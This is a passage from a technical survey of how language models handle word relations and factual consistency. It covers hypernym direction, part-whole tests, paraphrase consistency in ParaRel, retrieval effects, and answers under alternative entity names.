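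Recent models also have trouble with the direction of a relation. Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka (2026), in *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs*, gave 17 models two dictionary definitions and asked for the relation between them, once in each order. They left out definitions that contained the defined word, so a model couldn't just recognise "robin" and "bird" as a familiar pair. When one thing was a kind of the other, the models were right in both orders 22% of the time on average and in only one order 39% of the time. In 68% of these half-right cases, they gave the same label in both orders, as if each thing were a kind of the other.

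These averages include some weak models. GPT-5.6 Luna had an F-score of 0.72 on kind-of pairs, compared with 0.26 for random guessing. Scores might also have been higher with step-by-step reasoning, which the researchers turned off.

### "Therefore" and "because"

If something is a robin, it follows that it is a bird. Guerin and Chemla used this to test whether BERT handles logical words consistently with its own view of the nouns. In "It's a robin, ___ it's a bird", a model should prefer "therefore". In the reversed sentence, it should prefer "because". For each logical word $w$ they calculated

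$$s(w; h, c) = \log \frac{P(w \mid \text{It's a } h \text{ \_\_\_ it's a } c)}{P(w \mid \text{It's a } c \text{ \_\_\_ it's a } h)}$$

The score should be positive for "therefore" and six similar words, and negative for "because" and four similar words. The 5% of noun pairs with the highest $\sigma$ and the 5% with the lowest were examined separately. If BERT has a pair backwards, it should also put "therefore" in the backwards sentence to be consistent, so the test can find consistency even where BERT is wrong about the world.

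On the WordNet pairs, BERT-base scored 0.13 for "therefore", as expected, but 0.22 for "because". Both words tended to score higher on the best pairs than on the worst. BERT seemed to treat "because" as another word for "therefore".

Guerin and Chemla doubt that this fully explains the result. They rule out rarity as a cause, since "because" is about a hundred times as frequent as "therefore" in general English, although they didn't check BERT's training text. They also suggest that people, too, may not use "because" as the reverse of "therefore". "This is a bird, because it is a robin" sounds almost empty, while "This is a robin, because it is a bird" could be useful to someone who has to tell a robin from an orangutan. The results also varied between models. With ELECTRA, another model in the BERT family, "because" scored zero or below on all four sources.

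### From robin to bird to animal

The kind-of relation is also transitive: a robin is a bird and a bird is an animal, so a robin is an animal. In 2022, Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng tested this on BERT's vectors with about 4,000 word pairs and a classifier that gave each pair the label of the most similar pair in its training data. Cao and colleagues report in their study of relation geometry that when the classifier recognised two links like robin to bird and bird to animal, it also recognised the link from the first word to the last about 80% of the time.

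That figure may overstate what BERT's vectors contain. The training data included long links as well as short ones, so the classifier could learn directly what a long link looks like. Cao and colleagues trained theirs only on direct links, such as "robin" to "bird", and tested it on links of two to nine steps. The table gives its F-scores, averaged over these distances, minus the scores for random vectors:

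| Model | More general word | More specific word |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| ModernBERT | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| LLaDA 8B | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| FastText | −0.06 | −0.16 |

Subtracting the score for random vectors makes a large difference. Llama scored 0.55 for more general words before the subtraction, but the classifier reached about 0.40 with random vectors, which carry no meaning. Llama's advantage over random vectors also shrank with distance, staying above 0.10 for up to six steps and disappearing at nine.

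Cao and colleagues suggest that this is because distant words occur in different contexts. Sentences about gyms and buildings both mention things being inside them, but a sentence about "objects" may have nothing in common with one about a gym. A classifier that had learned a general rule should be less affected by these differences. However, the test examines only whether the long link can be detected from the two words' vectors, and a model could also work it out step by step from the two short links.

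The same study tested the direction of the relation by swapping the two words in each pair. The classifier had to label the pair correctly in one order and give the reverse label in the other. With Llama's vectors, it did so for 25% of the kind-of pairs, 18 percentage points more than with random vectors.

Diera and Scherp got much higher scores from the same version of Llama. Their classifier recognised 75% of hypernym pairs and 84% of pairs whose second word was more specific ("dog" and "beagle"). But the two words in each pair came from the same sentence, while Cao and colleagues took them from separate sentences. The classifier may also have learned to recognise general words like "animal", which would reveal the direction without any information about how the two words are related.

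### Stability and responsiveness together

Combining the two kinds of test gives four possible outcomes:

| | Responds to changed meaning | Doesn't respond to changed meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable under rewording** | No clear example | BERT on 18 familiar nouns |
| **Unstable under rewording** | Models given "un-" or "not" | Llama 2 7B on parts and wholes |

BERT was fairly stable on the 18 familiar nouns, choosing the right category out of nine for 14 of them in both the singular and the plural. But after "not", it preferred the false completion for all 18. Merely associating each noun with its category would produce the same stability.

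*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found that accuracy on the same content differed greatly depending on whether a prefix or the word "not" expressed the negation. This suggests that models can be responsive but unstable, following a negation in one form and missing it in another.

Proietti and Lenci (2025) tested Llama 2 7B on the part-of relation in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*. To pass, a model had to accept, for example, that a wheel is part of a car and reject the claim that a car is part of a wheel. Llama 2 often failed, and its results changed when they asked it to judge statements instead of answering questions.

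GPT-4 did best in that test, but it passed for at most 69% of the pairs from ConceptNet, which is too low to fill the remaining cell. A model would fill that cell only if it gave the same answer to every paraphrase of a question and a different answer when the meaning changed, with both tests using the same words.

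## Other word relations, human comparison and newer models

A low score is weak evidence about a model if people would also score low on the same prompts. WordNet leaves out many reasonable answers, so even a careful English speaker would lose points. In their 2024 evaluation, Cao and colleagues gave the same prompts to people and to six models, and tested five relations besides the usual hypernyms. The models were two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and Llama 3. The larger Llama has 70 billion parameters, more than 600 times as many as BERT-base.

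| Answer required | Example of a prompt | Wordings | Target words | Accepted answers per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More general word (hypernym) | A robin is a kind of ___ | 7 | 687 | 8.9 |
| More specific word (hyponym) | A bird, such as a ___ | 4 | 309 | 20.5 |
| Whole | A wall is a part of a ___ | 7 | 186 | 2.5 |
| Part | A building has a ___ | 6 | 144 | 2.9 |
| Opposite (antonym) | An ascent is the opposite of a ___ | 9 | 91 | 1.1 |
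| Synonym | An answer is also known as a ___ | 7 | 211 | 3.0 |

The wordings and target words combine into 10,507 prompts. Each prompt went to four of 48 crowd workers, who typed up to five nouns.

### Five measures

Soundness is P@1, which counts a model's top answer as correct if it matches any accepted answer, averaged over the wordings and then over the target words. Completeness is the share of accepted answers that a model finds when it may give as many answers as there are accepted ones.

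Symmetry applies only to opposites and synonyms, where the relation holds in both directions. A pair of words $w$ and $v$ counts if each word brings up the other among the top five answers:

$$\mu(w, v) = \mathbb{1}[v \in \text{top}_5(w)] \times \mathbb{1}[w \in \text{top}_5(v)]$$

Prototypicality measures how closely a model's answers match the ones people think of first. When asked what a wall is part of, people most often wrote "building", followed by "home", "house" and "room". A model gets half the credit for having the same first answer and up to half for listing the others in a similar order. Cao and colleagues left hyponyms and parts out of this measure because people's answers to those prompts were spread almost evenly over many words.

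The last measure, distinguishability, detects answers that belong to the wrong relation. Suppose a model completes "A wall is a part of a ___" with "building", "arch", "partition" and "house", in that order. Its first answer is right, so its soundness is perfect, but "arch" is listed as a part of a wall and "partition" as a more general word for one. If $\delta(r, s)$ is the average relative rank of words in relation $s$ when the prompt asks for relation $r$, then

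$$D(r, s) = \max\big(\delta(r, s) - \delta(r, r),\ 0\big)$$

The score is high when the right kind of word ranks well above the wrong kind. The summary score is the sum of $D$ over all 30 ordered pairs of the six relations.

### People and models on the same prompts

| Measure | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness, opposites | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Soundness, other five relations | 0.54 to 0.75 | typically about 0.30 |
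| Completeness, other five relations | 0.38 to 0.50 | below 0.25 |
| Symmetry, opposites | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Symmetry, synonyms | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Prototypicality, opposites | sets the standard | 0.44 |
| Prototypicality, hypernyms, wholes and synonyms | sets the standard | below 0.30 |
| Distinguishability, out of 30 | 21.3 | 12.3 |

For relations other than opposites, people's first answers matched the answer key only 66% of the time on average, so a perfect score isn't a realistic target. The models still did far worse. On distinguishability, people averaged 0.71 per pair of relations, compared with 0.41 for the larger Llama and 0.25 for BERT-base. People also had some trouble, mostly separating synonyms from more general or more specific words.

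The comparison favours people in two ways. Cao and colleagues pooled the answers of four people and ranked them by frequency, which pushes one person's odd answer down the list. They also told the participants to write nouns, while the models could produce any word. After "An answer is similar to a ___", the top three words of the two Llama models included "in" and "but". Some of the gap may therefore arise because the prompt didn't specify what sort of answer to give.

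The larger Llama's soundness was only 0.01 higher than the smaller one's, averaged over target words, and the smaller model generally did better on hypernyms and opposites. Word frequency explained little about the models' scores, with a median correlation below 0.30 for every measure and relation.

### Why opposites stand out

Both people and models did best on opposites. A lenient answer key can't explain this, because the key for opposites accepts barely more than one answer per word. People also agreed most about opposites, with every participant giving the same single word for 6.1% of those prompts, compared with 1.1% of the prompts about hypernyms.

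Cao and colleagues suggest that the models benefit from phrases like "day or night" and "ascent and descent", where opposites appear together. A model could learn from such phrases that "night" goes with "day" without learning how the two words are related. The models' mistakes on other relations fit this explanation. For the prompt "An answer is similar to a ___", people wrote "response", "reply" and "solution", but every model except the larger Llama ranked "question" first.

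When the prompt asked for any relation other than opposites, opposites were the wrong answers that BERT and RoBERTa separated least well from the right ones. Their high scores on opposites therefore overstate what they know about that relation, because a model that offers opposites whatever the prompt will do well when the prompt asks for them. The Llama models had a weaker preference for opposites, which showed mainly when the prompt asked for a synonym.

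### How much the wording mattered

Most of these results concern what the models know, or at least what they produce over a fixed set of wordings. They don't show what happens when the wording changes. For that, the useful figures are the scores for each model's best wording. The table gives soundness:

| Answer required | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
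| More general word | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| More specific word | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Whole | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Part | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Opposite | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Synonym | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

On opposites, the smaller Llama averaged 0.57 over nine wordings but scored 0.86 with the best one, close to the human average of 0.90. On synonyms, the larger Llama reached 0.65 with its best wording, within the range of human scores. Much of the gap between people and Llama on these two relations therefore comes from wordings that suit the model badly. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because the same words were used both to choose the best wording and to calculate its score, and because the human figures are averages over all wordings.

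No single wording was best for every model. For opposites and synonyms, the Llama models did best with prompts that explicitly refer to words as words, such as "The word 'ascent' has an opposite meaning of the word ___". BERT-large did best on opposites with "It is not likely to be both an ascent and a ___", and on synonyms with "also known as". A comparison based on one prompt could easily favour one type of model.

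Cao and colleagues also ran a preliminary test of whether the spread of scores differed between wordings. If a wording has accuracy $p$, the variance of its right-or-wrong scores is $p(1-p)$, so a difference in spread implies a difference in accuracy. For hypernyms, hyponyms and wholes, the spread of soundness scores differed significantly between wordings for all six models. For people, the spread did not differ significantly on any relation. This suggests that wording affects the models more than it affects people, though it doesn't prove that wording has no effect on people.

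RoBERTa-large, with only 355 million parameters, beat both Llama models at naming more specific words and parts. Llama did better in the opposite directions, from "robin" to "bird" or from "wall" to "building". Cao and colleagues connect this with the reversal curse, the finding that causal models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". The form of the test may also have contributed. RoBERTa fills a gap of exactly one token, which hints that a single word is missing. Llama can continue "A building has a ___" with an adjective or the start of a longer phrase, and either counts as an error.

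### Parts and wholes by prompt and by probability

The poor scores for parts could reflect the gap format more than the models' knowledge. In *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, Proietti and Lenci tested the same relation in other ways. They used about 1,000 parts that people had mentioned when describing objects and a similar number from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. The parts from ConceptNet are often more technical.

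One method was their two-way test, in which a model has to say yes to "Is the wheel a part of the car?" and no to the reverse. The other method involved no question. It compared the probabilities of the two statements, and the model passed if

$$\log P(\text{The wheel is a part of the car}) > \log P(\text{The car is a part of the wheel})$$

Questions and sentence probabilities gave different results for Llama 2 7B and its chat version. Both models answered most of the ordinary questions correctly, but their scores were around chance or well below it once the reversed questions were counted too. When sentence probabilities were compared, both models gave the correct statement the higher probability about 75% of the time. With unrelated objects, as in "The zebra is a part of the table", each order got the higher probability about equally often, so a general bias toward one order doesn't explain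 the 75%.

The two scores aren't directly comparable, because random answers would pass both questions in a pair 25% of the time, while a random choice between two statements would be right 50% of the time. A model that always says yes fails every question pair, regardless of what it knows. This habit would produce high scores on the ordinary questions and low scores on the reversed ones. Comparing the probabilities of two statements avoids this problem, but the model still gave the wrong statement a higher probability in about a quarter of the pairs, so the question format explains only part of the failure.

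GPT-4 did better with prompts, but different prompts gave slightly different results. On ConceptNet, it scored highest when answering questions, at 69%, and got 66% when judging statements. Proietti and Lenci tested sentence probabilities only on the two open models, so GPT-4 has no sentence-probability score to compare with its answers.

They also had the two chat models list the parts of objects. After some cleaning, 92.9% of the parts from Llama 2 were correct, as were 97.5% of a large sample from GPT-4. Listing parts correctly takes more than loose association, because roads and drivers are also associated with cars. Yet when asked questions based on these lists, Llama 2 failed on most of its own parts. GPT-4 passed on 81% of its parts when tested with questions and 75% when tested with statements. How well a model appears to understand the part-of relation can therefore depend on whether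 it has to name a part or judge a sentence about one.

The knowledge may be uneven because the model seems to represent parts of birds and parts of vehicles separately, without a general part-of relation. For each of four classes (vehicles, mammals, buildings and birds), Proietti and Lenci averaged the differences between the vectors for parts and wholes to get a direction in the vector space. They then measured how well individual pairs lined up with each direction. Pairs averaged 32 to 44 on the direction for their own class and between −2 and 9 on the directions for other classes. This resembles the classifier result for BERT, where information about known categories carried over poorly to new ones.

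### Having knowledge and using it

A model may know that dogs are mammals but fail to use that fact when answering a question about something else. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) tests the two abilities separately. It compares seven text-only language models with vision-language models, which can also take images as input. Developers made each vision-language model by training its text-only counterpart further on images and text.

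In TaxonomiGQA, the test of use, the model reads a description of a scene, such as "There is a dog on a yellow surfing board", and answers whether there are any dogs. Other versions of the question replace "dogs" with the WordNet hypernyms "canines", "mammals", "vertebrates" and "animals". These versions aren't paraphrases, since each hypernym is broader than "dogs", but the answer stays the same. To ensure this, Qin and colleagues left out questions where another object in the scene fell under the same hypernym.

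Each question comes with four false versions that name something absent from the scene, such as fruits. An item counts as correct only if the model gets all five right. There are 29,604 items, or 148,020 questions, and three scores:

- Overall accuracy is the share of all items that the model gets right.
- Conditional accuracy covers only the items with a hypernym, and only where the model got the original item right.
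- Hierarchical consistency gives credit only if the original item and every hypernym item in its chain are right. For the dog example, that means 25 correct answers.

Conditional accuracy is the closest measure to the singular and plural test, because it measures how often models still answer correctly after a question they got right is changed. The original questions were easy for the vision-language models, which answered 89% to 99% of them correctly when given the description, not counting the false versions. With only the question, they scored 49% to 60%, where guessing gives 50%.

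In six of the seven pairs, the vision-language model did better on TaxonomiGQA than the language model it was paired with, though the test contains no images. The exception was Llava-1.5, which did worse than Vicuna, the model it was built from. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the gains, because the models scored low without a description. Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo, which gained most, were also not trained on the image questions behind the test, while Llava-1.5 was.

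A tendency to answer "no" could still affect the scores. In about 40% of the items, the correct answer to all five questions is "no", for example when the question is about white dogs and the dog is brown. A model that always said "no" would therefore score about 40% overall. Further training on images may have made some models more likely to say "no", which would raise their scores on these items even if they didn't use categories any better.

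The test of knowledge, TAXOMPS, consists of direct questions about categories, such as "Is it true that a cat is a feline?" It uses the same 276 pairs of words, again with four false versions each. Most of the text-only models did well, and about as well as their vision-language counterparts. Qin and colleagues conclude that training on images leaves a model's knowledge of categories largely unchanged but helps it use that knowledge.

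They looked for the same contrast inside the models, most closely in the Qwen2.5 pair. The classifier errors come from their project page, *Vision and Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge* (2025):

| Qwen2.5 7B | Text-only | Vision-language |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | | |
| Correlation of word similarities with WordNet | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Extra similarity of hypernym pairs over false pairs | 0.04 | 0.03 |
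| **Use in a question** | | |
| Error in separating true from false hypernyms | 0.52 | 0.36 |

The models hardly differ in the first two rows, which concern the vectors of single words. The third row concerns the vector for a whole question, which the classifier had to sort by whether the question named a true hypernym of something in the scene. The classifier's error includes a penalty for points close to the boundary, so 0.52 isn't the share of questions it sorted wrongly.

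These figures support the distinction but do not settle it. When both models in a pair do well on TAXOMPS, the test can reveal little difference in their knowledge. TAXOMPS also has its own wording, so it too measures how models use their knowledge, only in an easier setting. The link between the vectors and the answers is a correlation. At the NeurIPS conference, Qin and colleagues added a test in which models had to extend an invented property, such as being "daxable", from a category to its members. The vision-language model did substantially better in five of the seven pairs, so its advantage isn't limited to one set of questions.

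### Categories that the image training left out

In a March 2026 follow-up, *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues tested whether a language model can use categories it learned from text when given pictures. They connected a Qwen3 language model to an image model trained without any text. They left both unchanged and trained only a small network between them, which converts the image model's output into input for the language model.

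In the strictest version, the training questions named only specific things, as in "Is there a koala in this image?" The test questions covered 53 general categories and used new images, as in "Is there an animal in this image?" With Qwen3 8B, the macro F1, which averages the F-scores for "yes" and "no", was 78.4, compared with 39.2 for always giving the more common answer. When the researchers replaced the weights of smaller language models with random ones, performance was close to chance, so the knowledge must have come from the text training.

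They had first checked that knowledge in text alone, with questions like "Is it true that a koala is a type of animal?" The two smaller Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, scored 78.5 and 88.5, while always answering "no" would have scored 46.7.

If the model simply followed a rule such as "if it's a crow, it's a bird", it shouldn't matter what the training images of crows look like. Xu and colleagues tested this by giving images the wrong names:

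| Training images (Qwen3 8B) | Macro F1 on general categories |
|---|---|
| Correct names | 78.4 |
| Names shuffled within a category (a penguin called "crow") | 79.8 |
| Names shuffled across categories (a kayak called "crow") | 50.0 |

The words "crow" and "bird" had the same relation in all three versions, but the model applied it much less well when the things called birds no longer looked alike. In a smaller experiment, the researchers exchanged whole categories so that, for example, all the pictures named as birds showed school supplies. The model scored 51.5, which was not significantly different from its score of 57.5 with the correct names. Chance was 34.7. The model could therefore apply the relation even when the pictures didn't show real birds, as long as they resembled one another.

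A model's knowledge of a category in text also didn't predict how well it recognised that category in images, but the visual similarity of the category's members did. A correct answer to a direct question about robins and birds is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will use the fact elsewhere. But switching from text to images is a much larger change than switching from singular to plural, so we can't infer from these results how the same models would complete "Robins are ___".

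### Singular and plural in current models

No published study seems to have repeated the singular and plural test of hypernyms on instruction-tuned models from 2025 or 2026. Ravichander and colleagues measured the fall only in BERT, which doesn't follow instructions. Cao and colleagues did not run a plural version on Llama 3. TAXOMPS and the text questions for Qwen3 use only the singular, and the recent ratings of statements like "Dogs are mammals" use only the plural. TaxonomiGQA contains questions of both kinds ("Are there any dogs?" and "Is there a boat that is green?"), but not as matched pairs.

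The fall may be smaller in current models. A question such as "Is it true that robins are birds?" names the category, so adjectives and participles can't compete with it as they did after "Carrots are ___". Current models were also trained on far more text, including more plural statements about categories. However, GPT-4's scores on parts and wholes changed between questions and statements, and Llama 3 often scored much higher with the best wording than with the average one.

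A fair repetition would ask about the same words in both forms and mix in false categories, so that a model couldn't pass by always answering yes. It would also need both rare and familiar words, since BERT did much better on a short list of familiar nouns than on the larger set.

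## Facts asked under different names and wordings

Rewording also changes models' answers about individual people, places and products. BERT-large correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in ___" with "Amsterdam", but it completed "Adriaan Pauw is native to ___" with "Madagascar" and "Adriaan Pauw is a ___-born person" with "Luxembourg". The example comes from ParaRel, a collection of paraphrases that Elazar, Kassner and colleagues built to measure how often rewording changes a model's answer (*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, 2021). Abhilasha Ravichander and Eduard Hovy worked on both this study and the earlier singular and plural test.

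### Paraphrases of the same fact

ParaRel has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as where someone was born or which company makes a product. Elazar and colleagues started with the single pattern that Petroni and colleagues had used for each relation. They added the correct paraphrases from an automatically generated collection, took more from Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and object of a known fact, and wrote others themselves. Graduate students checked a sample and agreed with them on 95.5% of the paraphrases and 98.3% of the control pairs, in which the two patterns had different meanings.

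The researchers measured consistency on the 31 relations that allow only one right answer. They left out relations like "shares a border with", because a model that names two different neighbours of Greece may be right both times. They also used closed-vocabulary scoring, so for a question about a birthplace, the model chose from a list of birthplaces.

For each fact, they compared the model's answers to every pair of wordings. If $\hat{y}_k$ is the answer to wording $k$ and there are $n$ wordings, the consistency for that fact is

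$$C = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{k<l} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_k = \hat{y}_l]$$

Five wordings of a question give ten pairs of answers. If a model answers "Edinburgh" four times and "London" once, six of the ten pairs agree, so the consistency is 60% even though 80% of the answers are the same.

The formula doesn't measure whether the answers are right. A program that always gives the most common answer for a relation scores 100%, so the researchers also counted the facts that a model got right in every wording. This is paired accuracy extended to more than two forms.

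| Score (%) | Right in the original wording | Consistency | Right in every wording | Right in at least one wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 23.1 | 100 | 23.1 | 23.2 |
| BERT-base | 45.8 | 58.5 | 27.0 | 63.0 |
| BERT-large | 48.1 | 61.1 | 29.5 | 65.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 39.0 | 52.1 | 16.4 | 56.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2 | 56.3 | 22.5 | 60.1 |

BERT-large found the right answer with at least one wording for 65.7% of the facts, but with every wording for only 29.5%. Its success depended on the wording for more than a third of the facts. Some of these successes must be luck, since a relation has almost nine wordings on average and each gives the model another chance to pick the right item from the list.

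Consistency also varied widely between relations. For BERT-large, it was 92% for capital cities and 44% for the owners of things. It was higher for facts that the model got right at least once (65.2%) than for those it always got wrong (48.1%).

Some of the patterns differ as little as "A robin is a ___" and "Robins are ___". BERT-large gave different answers for 21% of the pairs even when the two patterns used the same words in the same grammatical relation to the two names and differed only in details like tense or word order.

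### Training for consistency

Elazar and colleagues then trained BERT-base to give the same answer to different wordings. They couldn't simply penalize it for changing its first choice, because a first choice changes abruptly and training needs a quantity that changes gradually. Instead they compared the probabilities that BERT gave to all the candidate answers. If $Q_n$ and $Q_m$ are the probabilities for two wordings, the penalty is

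$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum_{n<m} \big[ D(Q_n \| Q_m) + D(Q_m \| Q_n) \big], \qquad D(Q \| R) = \sum_y Q(y) \log \frac{Q(y)}{R(y)}$$

The penalty is zero only when every wording gives the same probabilities. Training combined this penalty with BERT's usual objective of filling gaps correctly, on the same sentences. The training covered three relations (a work's original language, its original television network, and what a thing is named after), and the test covered 25 others.

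| Score on the 25 test relations (%) | Accuracy | Consistency | Right in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base before training | 45.6 | 58.2 | 27.3 |
| Gap filling only | 46.9 | 60.9 | 30.9 |
| Gap filling and consistency penalty | 47.4 | 64.0 | 33.2 |
| Consistency penalty only | 16.9 | 80.8 | 9.1 |

The full method raised consistency by 5.8 points, but training on gap filling alone produced almost half of this gain, so part of the benefit came from practice with this kind of sentence. Training with the penalty alone produced the highest consistency and by far the lowest accuracy, because a model can satisfy the penalty by giving the same wrong answer to every wording. The trained model did no better than the original on a reading comprehension test with reworded questions.

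*RoParQ* (2025) takes up the same aim with newer models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. It measures consistency from a model's accuracy on three rewordings of each question. If $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of these three accuracies for question $i$, the score is

$$\text{XParaCon} = -\log_2 \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma_i \right)$$

An average deviation of 0.25 gives a score of 2, and each halving of the deviation adds 1.

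### Larger models and retrieval

Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, compared two ways to raise consistency besides training: using a larger model and using a model that looks things up. They first removed faulty items from ParaRel, such as a games console that the data attributed to both Sony and Nintendo. This left 21,830 facts in 30 relations.

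To test the effect of model size, the researchers used LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. To test the effect of looking things up, they used Atlas, which retrieves 20 passages from Wikipedia and uses them to answer. The smaller version of Atlas has only 330 million parameters.

| Score (%) | Accuracy | Consistency | Right in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 48 | 60 | 29 |
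| LLaMA 7B | 67 | 67 | 36 |
| LLaMA 65B | 75 | 71 | 43 |
| Atlas-base | 80 | 74 | 42 |
| Atlas-base without passages | 41 | 60 | 24 |
| Atlas-large | 81 | 77 | 47 |

Making LLaMA nine times larger raised its consistency by only four points. Atlas-base, with about 0.5% as many parameters as the largest LLaMA, was slightly more consistent. Atlas was never meant to answer without passages, so its low score without them could exaggerate their benefit. But T5-base, the model Atlas was built from, scored about the same (59%), so the passages probably explain most of the difference.

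The search also depended on the wording, since only about half of the retrieved passages were the same for two paraphrases of a question. Hagström and colleagues therefore gave Atlas-base identical relevant passages for every wording of a question. Consistency rose from 74% to 79%, and accuracy stayed at 80%. Identical but irrelevant passages lowered consistency to 61%, so using the same text each time isn't enough by itself to make answers more consistent.

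Even with the same relevant evidence, about a fifth of the pairs disagreed. The test itself causes some of these disagreements. "Glasgow" and "Scotland" are both on the list of birthplaces, so a model that answers "Glasgow" to one wording and "Scotland" to another counts as inconsistent, although both could be true. Some patterns also produce awkward English, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh", and all the models were less consistent on sentences like this.

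*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports results for later models on about 140 questions. Rewording lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 94.4% to 90.5% and Llama 3 8B's from 30.0% to 26.6%. The two falls are similar, but Llama's answers changed much more often, which the accuracy figures don't show. On average, the most common answer to a question made up 96% of GPT-4.1's answers and only 60% of Llama's.

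### Changing only the name

ParaRel changes the words around a fixed name. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) instead kept the question and replaced the name of the person or thing it asks about.

The names come from Wikipedia's redirects, pages that forward readers from one name to an article with another title. For example, someone who looks up "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" arrives at the article "Pelé". Wikipedia's editors label many redirects by type, and they label this one as a birth name. The researchers combined these names with facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, to make pairs of questions such as "What is Pelé's occupation?" and "What is Edson Arantes do Nascimento's occupation?"

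Their dataset, RedirectQA, contains 14,672 facts and 15,888 pairs of a standard name (the article's title) and an alternative. They sorted the alternatives into three groups:

- Alternative names and abbreviations include birth names, pseudonyms, surnames and initials.
- Spelling variants differ in such things as accents or capital letters.
- Common errors include misspellings and incorrect names.

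They put the questions to 13 models, including Pythia, OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. A pair counted as consistent if the model was right under both names or wrong under both. Two wrong answers counted, even if they differed, because the test measures whether a model can reach a fact through one name but not the other, and a model that fails under both gives no sign of that.

This definition has the drawback that a model that knows nothing is perfectly consistent. The researchers therefore also split the results by whether the model was right under the standard name. The effect of the split is easy to see in an earlier version of the dataset, which Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipediaリダイレクト情報を活用したエンティティベース質問応答データセットの構築*, tested on Pythia-12B. The third column of the table follows from their counts:

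| Type of alternative name | Pairs | Consistent (%) | Right under the alternative when right under the standard name (%) | Right under the alternative when wrong under the standard name (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative names and abbreviations | 4,731 | 88.0 | 68.6 | 5.9 |
| Spelling variants | 7,104 | 90.0 | 84.2 | 5.8 |
| Common errors | 705 | 89.6 | 71.3 | 4.0 |
| All | 12,468 | 89.2 | 79.8 | 5.8 |

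Of the facts that Pythia got right under the standard name, it got 16% wrong when the spelling changed and 31% wrong when the question used a different name or an abbreviation. The third column shows little difference between types of name because it also includes the 62% of all pairs in which Pythia was wrong under both names.

The 13 models in the 2026 study were consistently more robust to small changes in spelling than to aliases and abbreviations. This pattern largely held when the researchers reworded the question. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) similarly reports that all three models it tested reliably matched slightly misspelled names of public figures to the right person.

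*Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) found no significant effect from changing how the questions named their subjects. But one of the changes, from "Tolstoi, Lev Nikolaevich" to "Lev Nikolaevich Tolstoi", kept every word, so the result is compatible with Pythia's losses when the words were different.

An alternative name can also make a question harder to understand. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) points out that "Obama" can mean Barack or Michelle Obama. RedirectQA contains hundreds of surnames and given names used alone, and a person might also misunderstand a question that uses one. Part of the loss for alternative names may come from this ambiguity rather than from difficulty recalling the fact.

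### When only the alternative name works

A model sometimes answers a question about a person correctly only when the question uses the person's lesser-known name. When asked for the occupation of George Clanton, an American musician, Pythia-12B answered "boxer". When the question used "Mirror Kisses", a name under which Clanton also released music, the model answered "singer". Nishida and colleagues note that he is probably better known as George Clanton.

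In the earlier dataset, this happened in 471 pairs, compared with 870 in which only the standard name worked. Some of the 471 are probably lucky guesses, since "singer" is a common occupation and "Mirror Kisses" sounds more like a musical act than a boxer. The model may also have guessed right under some standard names. When the question spelled baseball player Carl Pavano's first name "Karl", the model answered ice hockey, so its correct answer under "Carl" could have been a guess too. The counts alone can't separate changes in recall from changes in guessing.

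Nishida and colleagues also asked Pythia-12B directly whether two names refer to the same thing, with questions like "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" It answered "yes" for only 33% of the true pairs and "no" for 71% of the false ones, an average accuracy of 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. For spelling variants it answered "yes" for only 31% of the true pairs, even though switching between spelling variants changed its answers to factual questions least. A model can evidently give the same answer under two names without being able to confirm that they are equivalent. However, Pythia isn't trained to follow instructions, and the low scores may partly reflect a tendency to answer "no".

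### How often the name occurs

In the BERT test, word frequency was only weakly related to success. RedirectQA allows a more precise test because it includes several names for each person or thing. If a model stored facts separately for each name, its accuracy should depend on how often that name occurs in its training text. If it stored them once for each person or thing, its accuracy should depend only on the total number of mentions under all names.

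Nishida and colleagues tested this on ten models whose training text is public. They used a program to search the text for mentions of each Wikipedia subject, counting both mentions of the exact name in the question and mentions of any of the subject's names. For Pythia-12B, the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of the count was 0.18 for the exact name and 0.22 for all names.

The two counts tend to rise together, so the researchers calculated partial correlations, which measure the link between two quantities after removing what a third one explains:

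$$\rho_{XY \mid Z} = \frac{\rho_{XY} - \rho_{XZ}\,\rho_{YZ}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{XZ}^2)(1-\rho_{YZ}^2)}}$$

Here $X$ is one of the counts, $Y$ is accuracy and $Z$ is the other count. The table gives the results for five of the models:

| Model | Standard name: count for all names | Standard name: count for exact name | Alternative name: count for all names | Alternative name: count for exact name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
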